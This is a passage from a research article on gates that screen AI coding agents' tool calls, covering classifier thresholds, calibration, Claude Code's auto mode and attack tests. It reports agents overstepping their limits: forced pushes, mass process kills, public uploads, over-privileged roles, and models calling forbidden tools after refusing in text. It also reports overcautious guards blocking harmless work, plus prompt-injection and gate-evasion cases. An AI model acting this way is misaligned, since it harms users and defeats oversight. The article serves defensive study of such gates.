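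Noyan scored the two models on precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, and recall, the share of needed permissions that the model granted. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the 15 permissions. Noyan also measured residual risk. He gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm it could do, added up the weights of the wrongly granted permissions for each task, and averaged these sums over the test set. The weights of all 15 permissions total 31.

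| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Average precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Residual risk per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a needed permission | 21% | 11% |

With only 100 test tasks, the difference in macro-F1 is too small to be meaningful. The models erred in opposite directions. RoBERTa granted the agent less unnecessary access, but it also withheld access needed for one task in five. The agent would fail those tasks or have to ask a person for more access. A baseline that only counted words did much worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.70, so deciding what access to grant requires some understanding of the task.

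Noyan also measured how much the classifier reduced agents' permissions, compared with giving every agent all 15. A fixed limit for each department removed 28 per cent of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised that to 84 per cent. The measure includes removed permissions that a task needed, so it overstates the benefit.

The comparison has other limits. Haiku did not reason in writing, so the result doesn't show that an encoder can match a judge that does. All the tasks were legitimate, and the training and test tasks came from the same six departments. Noyan expected the encoder to be faster, based on published benchmarks, but did not time the two models side by side.

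On a broader set of tasks, Rafe and Das found that training on labelled examples clearly improved results. A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, with fewer than half a billion parameters, agreed with the reference answers on 79.3 per cent of workflow decisions, compared with 73.2 per cent for Jev and 41 per cent for an encoder without such training. On 77 kinds of banking query, the fine-tuned model reached 95.0 per cent and Jev 82.1 per cent. So a team with stable labels and plenty of labelled commands has good reason to train its own classifier. But a product whose users write their own rules can't retrain for each one, which is why Beno tested only models that accept new rules with the request.

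### Thresholds for different levels of risk

A classifier that scores each label separately can also have a separate threshold for each label. Noyan divided the permissions into high, medium and low risk and set a threshold for each group. The score is the probability that a task needs a permission, so a higher threshold is stricter, whereas in a gate that scores danger a higher threshold is more lenient.

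Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.65 to two permissions, a high-risk one to read the database and a low-risk one. If the thresholds are 0.7 for high risk, 0.5 for medium and 0.3 for low, the system denies permission to read the database and grants the other. With a single threshold of 0.5, it grants both.

Noyan ran each model over the test tasks once, stored the scores and applied six sets of thresholds to them:

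| Thresholds (high / medium / low risk) | RoBERTa: residual risk | RoBERTa: tasks with all they need | Haiku: residual risk | Haiku: tasks with all they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 78% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 82% | 1.26 | 89% |
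| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |

Replacing RoBERTa's single threshold of 0.5 with separate thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 cut the residual risk from 0.65 to 0.53 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The improvement is modest, and the test was small.

The sweep also shows that much of the first comparison's gap in residual risk, 0.63 for RoBERTa against 1.12 for Haiku, came from where the thresholds happened to lie. With a strict threshold of 0.8 throughout, Haiku gave 78 per cent of tasks all they needed at a residual risk of 0.67. RoBERTa did so for 79 per cent of tasks at a residual risk of 0.53, which is still better but by a much smaller margin. Only Haiku could give more than 84 per cent of tasks all they needed.

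Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a classifier would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks were denied a permission they needed and average precision was at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions with any set of thresholds. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases helped RoBERTa more than any change of threshold, but 18 per cent of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

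Database access accounted for 34 per cent of RoBERTa's residual risk. Noyan attributes this to the label, which covers both harmless and sensitive data, and expects splitting the label to help more than using a better classifier.

### From a score to a decision

In the policy engine Beno describes, each rule specifies whether to allow an action, block it or ask the developer. By default, the engine blocks a forced push and asks before the agent replaces the contents of a file. When several rules match one command, fixed code combines their decisions. A developer who wants to be asked about forced pushes can change that setting without changing the classifier or the other rules. Making the same change with a generative judge means rewriting its instructions and testing whether other verdicts have shifted.

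If the scores are reliable probabilities, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *B* the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper on average when

```
p × M > (1 - p) × B,   that is, when   p > B / (M + B)
```

If a miss costs as much as 20 false blocks, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ratio with Jev on 500 emails, about half of them phishing, and the rule flagged 498. Jev was underconfident, meaning that its probabilities were less extreme than its accuracy justified, so it gave nearly all the genuine emails a phishing probability above 4.8 per cent. A similar problem arose when Jev assigned priorities to support tickets, where setting a priority too low was counted as twice as costly as setting it too high. Choosing the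 priority with the lowest expected cost led to more than twice the actual cost of taking Jev's most probable answer.

A developer can often correct such probabilities with a method called temperature scaling. It takes a set of labelled examples, finds the single number *T* that makes the probabilities fit them best, and adjusts every later probability:

```
p' = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 - p)^(1/T))
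```

With *T* = 0.5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2 per cent, which is below the 4.8 per cent line. The formula needs only the probabilities, so it also works for hosted models that return nothing else. But it never changes which of two actions scores higher, so it can't make a classifier better at separating dangerous commands from safe ones.

A model's probabilities have to be corrected separately for each task. Rafe and Das measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's probabilities and the share of its answers that were right. Jev's error was about 3 percentage points on workflows and on sorting requests, but 25 points on social science questions. Kev-9B, an open decision model, came with a temperature correction that its developer had fitted on questions with few options. On questions with 150 options, that correction raised the error from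 5 points to 38.

A threshold that works on one task can therefore be nearly useless on another. Rafe and Das looked for thresholds that would keep errors among the accepted answers at about 5 per cent. With those thresholds, Jev could decide 93 per cent of the request-sorting cases by itself, but only 17 per cent of the workflow cases. In a gate, the other 83 per cent would go to a person or a slower model. Developers need labelled commands of their own to find out how many cases their gate could decide by itself.

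### Repeatable verdicts

A team that runs its own classifier can freeze the weights and number each version, so the same command gets the same score next month. After an incident, the team can replay the command to see why the gate allowed it. When Rafe and Das repeated requests to the open decision models, they got identical probabilities each time, while Jev changed 1.3 per cent of its answers on the repeated workflow questions.

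The provider of a hosted model controls its weights. TypeSafe released version 1.14 of Jev about a month after the launch, and Perplexity withdrew one of the models in Beno's study before the work was finished. Requesting a specific version reduces the risk of such changes but doesn't eliminate it. Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, and the share of dangers they caught changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues checked for such drift by sending the same 200 test items at the start of each session and comparing the answers with the last accepted run. A gate's operators could do the same with a set of known commands.

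Results also vary with how a rule is worded. When Sharma and colleagues had Jev apply a simple rule for prioritizing support tickets, its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between ordinary rewordings of the rule. Microsoft's report that its decision model rarely changes its answer is more reassuring, but it concerns a different model and comes from that model's maker.

The names of the options also affect the answers. When Rafe and Das swapped the words "yes" and "no" but kept each option's description, Jev changed about half of its answers on the workflow questions. The swap was artificial, but it shows that a badly chosen name can outweigh the description. With neutral names, such as digits, the effect nearly disappeared.

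A classifier trained for one fixed question avoids this problem because the question is not part of its input. Sharma and colleagues trained a small encoder on the same kinds of tickets and emails, and it classified every test item correctly under every wording of the question. The perfect score reflects test items built from templates, but the stability across question wordings would carry over to harder data. The encoder's verdicts can still change with the wording of the command.

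### What the agent learns from a refusal

After every block, AgentWarden sends the agent the same notice that the session does not permit the operation. In one test, its model blocked about 22 harmless file writes, and the notice would not have helped the agent find an acceptable way to do the same work.

TRIAD, Sun and colleagues' gate, gives the agent much more information. Its guard model writes a short analysis of what the user wants, where the agent's plan departs from it and what the risk is, then chooses whether the agent should proceed, revise or refuse. If it chooses revision, the agent reads the analysis and proposes a new step, up to three times. Sun and colleagues tested the gate on ordinary tasks into which an attacker had inserted an instruction. Averaged over four agents, the gate cut the attack success rate from 74 to 10 per cent and raised the completion rate for the user's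 own task from 28 to 69 per cent.

A gate that only blocks actions can also stop attacks, but it tends to keep the agent from finishing its tasks. In the same framework, a guard model trained to give safety ratings kept the success rate of attacks on one agent below 10 per cent, but the agent finished fewer than 2 per cent of its tasks.

Before its special training, TRIAD's guard model also wrote an analysis in the same format, but it refused so often that the agents completed only about 26 per cent of their tasks. The written text alone therefore does not explain the improvement, much of which came from learning when to ask for a revision. A classifier could have a "revise" label with a prepared message, and the experiment does not show how much worse that would do.

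Feedback also depends on the gate noticing the danger. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks with a hidden hazard, such as clearing the YouTube entries from a browsing history that also held other entries. The guard model explained each block in writing and allowed two more attempts. The agent completed 28 tasks safely both with and without the guard, and unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15 with it. In a separate test, the same guard judged just half of the actions from such tasks correctly, so the agent probably never received a useful warning in most of the unsafe runs.

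To help the agent, a gate needs to explain only the actions it blocks. If a classifier blocked 10 calls out of 1,000 and a language model took ten seconds to explain each refusal, the explanations would add 100 seconds. Running TRIAD's check on all 1,000 calls would add 85 minutes. The language model's explanation might misstate what led to the high score, but the agent could still use it if it correctly described what the user has allowed.

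## What does a gate in everyday use catch?

Claude Code's auto mode, the gate that blocked the deletion of the server branches, became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans on 14 August 2026. Its first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that passes most actions and sends the rest to a slower check, which reasons in writing about the same input. Anthropic has published error rates for the quick check alone and for the two together. Comparing them shows how adding written reasoning affects a gate that developers use every day.

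### Which actions reach a model

Auto mode handles tool calls in three tiers, and most calls run without any model reviewing them. The harness first allows calls that match the user's own rules and calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those changes later with version control. A model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project folder.

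Users' own rules could easily defeat this arrangement, since many people had allowed every command beginning with "python". The harness therefore suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code when auto mode starts. Narrow rules stay in force, such as one for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each command must then wait for its decision.

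Because of the exemption for project files, the classifier normally doesn't screen an edit the agent makes to a source file with its editing tool, even if the edit damages the file. It would screen a shell command that did the same damage, unless one of the user's rules allowed the command.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for the agent. The harness leaves out the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

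Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its own action. An agent about to delete a branch may have written that the user implicitly approved the deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept the claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send `.env`, which usually holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". If the agent obeys, the classifier receives the command that sends the passwords but not the file that prompted it. It can still block the command, because the user never asked to send passwords anywhere.

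In the case of the forced push, this choice withholds useful evidence from the classifier. Git's message that the server has newer commits would show that a colleague's work is at stake, but it is a tool result, so the classifier receives only the `--force` flag and the user's request. Microsoft's design passes tool results to its decision model in a separate field, which gives the model more facts but also exposes it to anything an attacker has written in them.

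Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some of the missing facts without passing on raw tool output. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic reports that the gate also checks before a push whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Anthropic compared several inputs for the classifier before choosing this one. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to avoid false blocks, even though they also give it more chances to infer permission the user never gave.

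An agent can delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, and write the subagent's instructions. Those instructions look like the user's messages to a classifier that checks only the subagent's work, so every task appears authorized. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the instructions before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the first agent wrote them. The classifier then checks the subagent's actions as they come and reviews the whole record at the end. If it finds a problem in that final review, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

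Auto mode also includes a separate detector that scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious text. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning and then lead to a tool call that the classifier accepts.

### Block rules, exceptions and permission

The classifier only decides whether to block an action, but its prompt contains a long list of rules. In March 2026 it had more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By November the list in Anthropic's documentation had more than forty entries. Some are very specific, such as one for deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name, and one for disabling a test that guards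 a login or access check.

The prompt also tells the model to judge an action by its effect rather than its wording. A chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model is supposed to evaluate the script's contents.

Anything outside the project folder and the servers configured for the project counts as external. This includes the company's own storage until someone describes it in the settings, in ordinary prose, as they would to a new engineer.

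Hard blocks take precedence, and neither an exception nor a user's request can override them. The built-in hard block covers sending private data outside. Soft blocks cover actions such as forced pushes and production deployments (releasing software to the live system), and either an exception or an explicit request from the user can lift them. One standard exception covers installing packages that the project already lists as requirements.

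An explicit request has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Force-push this branch" permits a forced push, but "clean up the repo" does not, and neither does "you can force-push", because it names no branch. The permission normally covers one action, so the next forced push needs new permission. In the earlier example, the user asked the agent only to fix a test and push the result, so under these rules the classifier should block `git push --force origin main`.

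Anthropic can change the policy by editing text, and it has done so. In March the standard rules blocked any direct push to `main`. By November they allowed ordinary pushes to every branch of the project except those whose names indicate publishing or deployment. The default model had also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. The March error rates therefore describe an earlier gate, though one with the same two-stage design.

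### One word against written reasoning

Both stages use the same model and the same prompt except for the instruction at the end, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation and process its prompt quickly. The final instruction tells the first stage to err on the side of blocking and the second to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage is therefore a generative judge, although Anthropic calls the whole check a classifier.

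Anthropic based its March figures on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused at the time or a later review had flagged. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, many disguised.

| | False blocks in real work | Misses among real overeager actions | Misses among invented data thefts |
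|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Without the second stage, the gate would block too many harmless calls to be usable. In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 17, close to the limit of twenty refusals per session. With both stages, the gate would block fewer than one on average.

Misses rose because of the way the stages connect. The second stage receives only the actions that the first has flagged. If the first stage passes a dangerous command, the command runs, and the second stage never gets a chance to stop it. All the second stage can do is confirm a block or lift it. Let *m₁* be the share of dangerous actions that the first stage passes, and *m₂* the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases. Then

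```
miss rate of the gate = m₁ + (1 - m₁) × m₂
```

Since *m₂* cannot be negative, the gate's miss rate cannot fall below *m₁*. Even with a perfect second stage, the gate would have missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. To miss fewer, Anthropic would have to make the first stage stricter or send the second stage some of the actions that the first had passed.

The same formula gives the second stage's own error rate, *m₂*, which is the share of dangerous actions caught by the first stage's one-word answer that the second stage then released. For the overeager actions, *m₂* is (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066), or about 11 per cent, and for the invented thefts it is about 4 per cent. The second stage also released about 95 per cent of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, since false blocks fell from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. So the second stage's written reasoning separated dangerous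 actions from harmless ones quite well.

The second stage wrote out its reasoning, but it also lacked the first stage's instruction to lean towards blocking, so the difference in their results doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more lenient. A fair comparison would adjust the one-word check until it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, and then count its misses. Anthropic's post doesn't include this comparison, but a one-word check adjusted this way might well miss more than 17 per cent.

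The arrangement also keeps most of a classifier's speed. In the earlier example, which used invented times, a one-word verdict takes 100 milliseconds and a written one takes four seconds. If the second stage runs on 8.5 per cent of harmless calls, checking a harmless call takes about 0.44 seconds on average, compared with four seconds if every call went straight to the written check.

### Why dangerous actions got through

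In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, it took the user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for review) as permission for a forced push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

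The figures fit that account. The second stage, which can weigh what the user meant, added about 10 of the 17 percentage points of misses. The reasoning that lets a model recognize that the user did not ask for an action can also lead it to conclude wrongly that the user did. This may also explain why the miss rate was much lower on the invented thefts, since users rarely say anything that sounds like permission to send passwords to a stranger.

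Anthropic's March launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the model can miss a risk when the user's intent is unclear or when it knows too little about the user's systems. Both problems were present in the job-cancelling case from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Nothing in the command showed whose job it was. The gate is designed to block this action because the user had not named the job.

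Anthropic called the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number", and in May restated it as catching roughly 83 per cent of overeager behaviour. The rate is based on only about nine misses, so the sampling error is large. It also depends heavily on the type of request. An independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found a miss rate of 81 per cent.

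Anthropic says that auto mode is clearly better for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably worse for people who read every command carefully. How much the drawback matters depends on how many people read that carefully.

### Human reviewers on the same commands

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode.

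The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the gate blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester checking the commands that the gate allowed would have added very little. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5 per cent, so the gate and a tester together would have stopped 89.6 per cent instead of 89. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the gate blocked, so the ones it allowed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

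The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed the same. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

One reason the testers caught so few dangerous commands may be that the code was not theirs, and a person in a test environment can reasonably assume that a command won't destroy anything important. Developers working on their own company's database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was judging their work, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. Even so, developers would have to catch them several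 times as often as the testers did to match the gate.

The gate's 89 per cent was measured on clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to catch than cases that depend on what the user meant. The study did not report how often the gate blocked safe commands, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's March figure of 0.4 per cent for false blocks suggests that auto mode does not work by blocking indiscriminately, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different actions. Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run.

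### Evidence from real sessions

Auto mode is also the default inside Anthropic, and the company has described three actions that it prevented there:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
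- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. None of the three involved an attacker, and all fit the pattern of an agent doing more than its user wanted. They show that the gate can stop serious damage in real work. But Anthropic chose the examples and all of them are successes, so we can't tell from them how many similar actions the gate missed.

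Counts of blocked actions are no more informative. Anthropic cites its customer Gusto, a payroll company, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", because the gate refuses at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions there. False blocks alone could produce that number. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and checks 25 of them in a session, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 9.5 per cent. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to learn whether the refusals at Gusto were useful.

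Anthropic compared the outcomes of manual approval and auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

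These sessions had real consequences, unlike those in the study with paid testers. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic did not publish the real ones, which could just as well widen the gap.

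The users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. People who turned it on may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions than people who stayed with manual approval. The result is consistent with a safer gate, but the comparison can't separate the gate's effect from differences between the users, as a trial that assigned the modes at random could.

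### Evidence from attacks

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary sessions, so testers often create them. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and held back a separate set. Anthropic strengthened the gate, mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as the state of the repository and whether it was public.

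On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks that Apollo had shared. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The combined figure slightly understates the miss rate on unseen attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the gate. If the old version also missed 12 per cent of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8 per cent of them. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

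The August results include a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. The company tested 72 scenarios in which the agent meets planted instructions, such as ones aimed at stealing data or money, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

This result is very weak evidence about the gate, because the models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With all permission checks turned off, attacks in the same test succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. A gate that allowed everything would have scored almost as well. Auto mode also includes the detector that scans tool results, so the small remaining difference could not be credited to the classifier alone.

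OpenAI's automatic reviewer appears to have prevented about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time (137 successes) with full access and 5.83 per cent (42 successes) with the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

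The Claude gate made slightly more difference in a separate test. According to the news site The Decoder, no attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios, but only with auto mode turned on. Auto mode must therefore have stopped some attacks that would otherwise have worked.

All these tests used attacks prepared in advance. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5 to 6 per cent of the time. Willison wrote in August that he would like to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, and asked for more independent confirmation.

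Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that later that month an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, got planted web content past auto mode, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. The reply is at least consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which says auto mode reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety, and advises users to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves.

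### After a block

In March the agent received a reason with each refusal. By November, in most sessions, it received only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", even when the second stage had written out its reasoning. The user can open a list of refused actions and mark one to be retried. If the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict, the harness refuses the action.

An agent can try again after a refusal, so a dangerous action gets more than one chance to pass. If an agent keeps proposing new ways to do the same harmful thing, and each has an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 43 per cent over three attempts and 84 per cent over ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has flagged one version as unauthorized will probably flag the next. Still, the calculation explains why auto mode limits how many refusals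 an agent can receive before a person has to step in.

That limit depends on having someone to ask. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit, but by November it no longer did. The refused action still doesn't run, though the agent keeps working and can propose others, with the classifier as the only reviewer.

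## What happens when a danger fits none of the labels?

Anthropic has kept adding block rules to auto mode, but however long such a list gets, an agent can still propose a harmful action that no rule covers. The gate's response to that action depends on how its classifier turns scores into a verdict.

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow data-processing job, and the agent proposes this command for Amazon's cloud:

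```
aws ec2 run-instances --instance-type p5.48xlarge --count 500
```

The gate's classifier has four labels: safe, deletion, data theft and privilege escalation (gaining more access than the agent started with). The command rents 500 large servers, which would cost $25,000 an hour if each were $50 an hour. It deletes nothing, sends no data outside and gains no new privileges, so none of the three danger labels fits. The scores below are invented.

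### When the labels compete

| Label | Score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.0 | 7.39 | 69% |
| Deletion | 0.5 | 1.65 | 15% |
| Data theft | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Privilege escalation | −0.5 | 0.61 | 6% |

Softmax must divide all the probability among these four labels, so "safe" gets 69 per cent. A gate that picks the most probable label allows the command. So does a gate that blocks commands when the three dangerous labels reach a combined threshold of 50 per cent, because here they total 31. The 69 per cent only means that the command resembles the safe training examples more than it resembles deletion, theft or escalation. The classifier has no label for ruinous spending, so it does not compare the command with examples of it.

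Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score, which gives −8.0, −9.5, −9.9 and −10.5, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even if very low scores meant that every label fitted badly, the gate could not detect this from the probabilities.

More training data can make the problem worse. The people who label the training commands have the same four choices, so they will label a command to rent one server "safe". After enough such examples, the "safe" score for the 500-server command might rise to 5.0. The probability of "safe" would then be 98 per cent, and the gate would allow the command with even less sign of doubt.

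### When each danger has its own output

A classifier can instead make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each danger. For the server command, it might give deletion a probability of 4 per cent, data theft 7 per cent and privilege escalation 10 per cent. These probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent, so low scores for every danger don't force a "safe" label. But they are also too low to trigger an alarm, and the gate's code allows any command that doesn't trigger one.

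All three answers are correct, unlike in an ordinary miss, where a deletion scores 0.4 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would catch the deletion. It could catch the server command only by mistaking it for privilege escalation, and it would stop many harmless commands by the same mistake. A test set built from the same three dangers would not reveal the problem, because the classifier could get every item right and still let the agent rent the servers.

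### Labels made for another kind of harm

Many gates use a classifier built for a different purpose. Llama Guard's labels, for example, cover harmful content in conversations. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested one version, Llama-Guard-3-8B, on two sets of agent tasks. The first was a small collection of tool calls, including leaks of personal data, forbidden payments and destructive commands. The second contained 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark.

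Llama Guard missed 15 per cent of the violations in the first set and 46 per cent of the attackers' goals in the second. It wrongly flagged about the same share of acceptable items in both, 9 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second.

Ray concludes that a list of harmful content carries over only partly to violations of an agent's rules. An instruction to forward an invoice to a new address, for example, contains nothing violent or hateful. The second set was also harder because it didn't record who had given each instruction, and some would have been acceptable from the user. But general language models that rated the same items for risk did better at similar false-block rates, so the missing context does not explain the whole gap. The sample is also small, with only 35 goals, of which 54 per cent is 19.

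Agents' refusals show a similar mismatch between text and actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six language models tools for tasks such as querying patient records, then asked for things the rules forbade. All six sometimes refused the request in their written reply but called the forbidden tool anyway. A third of the 17,420 runs used a system prompt with an instruction to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, but the mismatch still occurred 219 times in those runs.

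This may be less strange than it sounds, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text by the model's last message, after all its tool calls. Some of these models may have fetched the records first and then declined to show them. The order hardly matters for a gate, because the forbidden call has already run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use directly, using 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made an unsafe tool call for 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat.

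Both studies tested the agents themselves rather than a separate classifier, so they support Ray's explanation only by analogy. But they suggest that a model trained to recognize harmful text may not have learned which tool calls cause harm.

Beno cites an evaluation by Yixuan Liu of Jev and three other decision models on security tasks, which found that overall accuracy can hide kinds of attack that the models confidently miss. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) reports that Jev caught more than 90 per cent of instructions planted in ordinary documents but let through 25.5 per cent of harmful requests. Laya, an open decision model, let through 81.5 per cent of the same requests. The labels for those requests are noisy, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two models is large.

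Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured how confident classifiers are when they miss prompt injections. They collected 47,611 texts, of which 41,981 contained prompt injections, most of them from one benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 64.9 per cent of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average attack probability of 0.16. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier trained to detect prompt injections, missed 93.2 per cent. It gave the missed attacks an average probability of 0.01, which means it rated them about 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

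These models had a label for the danger they were screening for, but the attacks were unlike the ones they handled well. If a model can be wrong about a listed danger with 99 per cent confidence, a low score is even weaker evidence about a danger that is not on the list.

### Writing the missing rule

The simplest fix is to add a label. A decision model can take a new rule as text, without further training. Beno's study tested how well such rules work. The models judged tool calls for a policy engine from the company Agent Approve, in which each rule describes a type of action, such as permanently deleting data or reading passwords. The study covered 22 decision models from 15 companies and two general models that wrote their probabilities as text.

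The data were 2,643 invented tool calls in 106 groups, each built around a scenario such as cleaning up a repository or messaging a colleague. Many harmless calls closely resembled dangerous ones. They included dry runs, which only report what a command would do, and notes that quoted a deletion command. GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them again without access to the first labels, and the two agreed on 99.9 per cent. Beno set aside 1,108 calls from 44 scenarios as a holdout (data kept back for the final test) and sealed them before any model ran.

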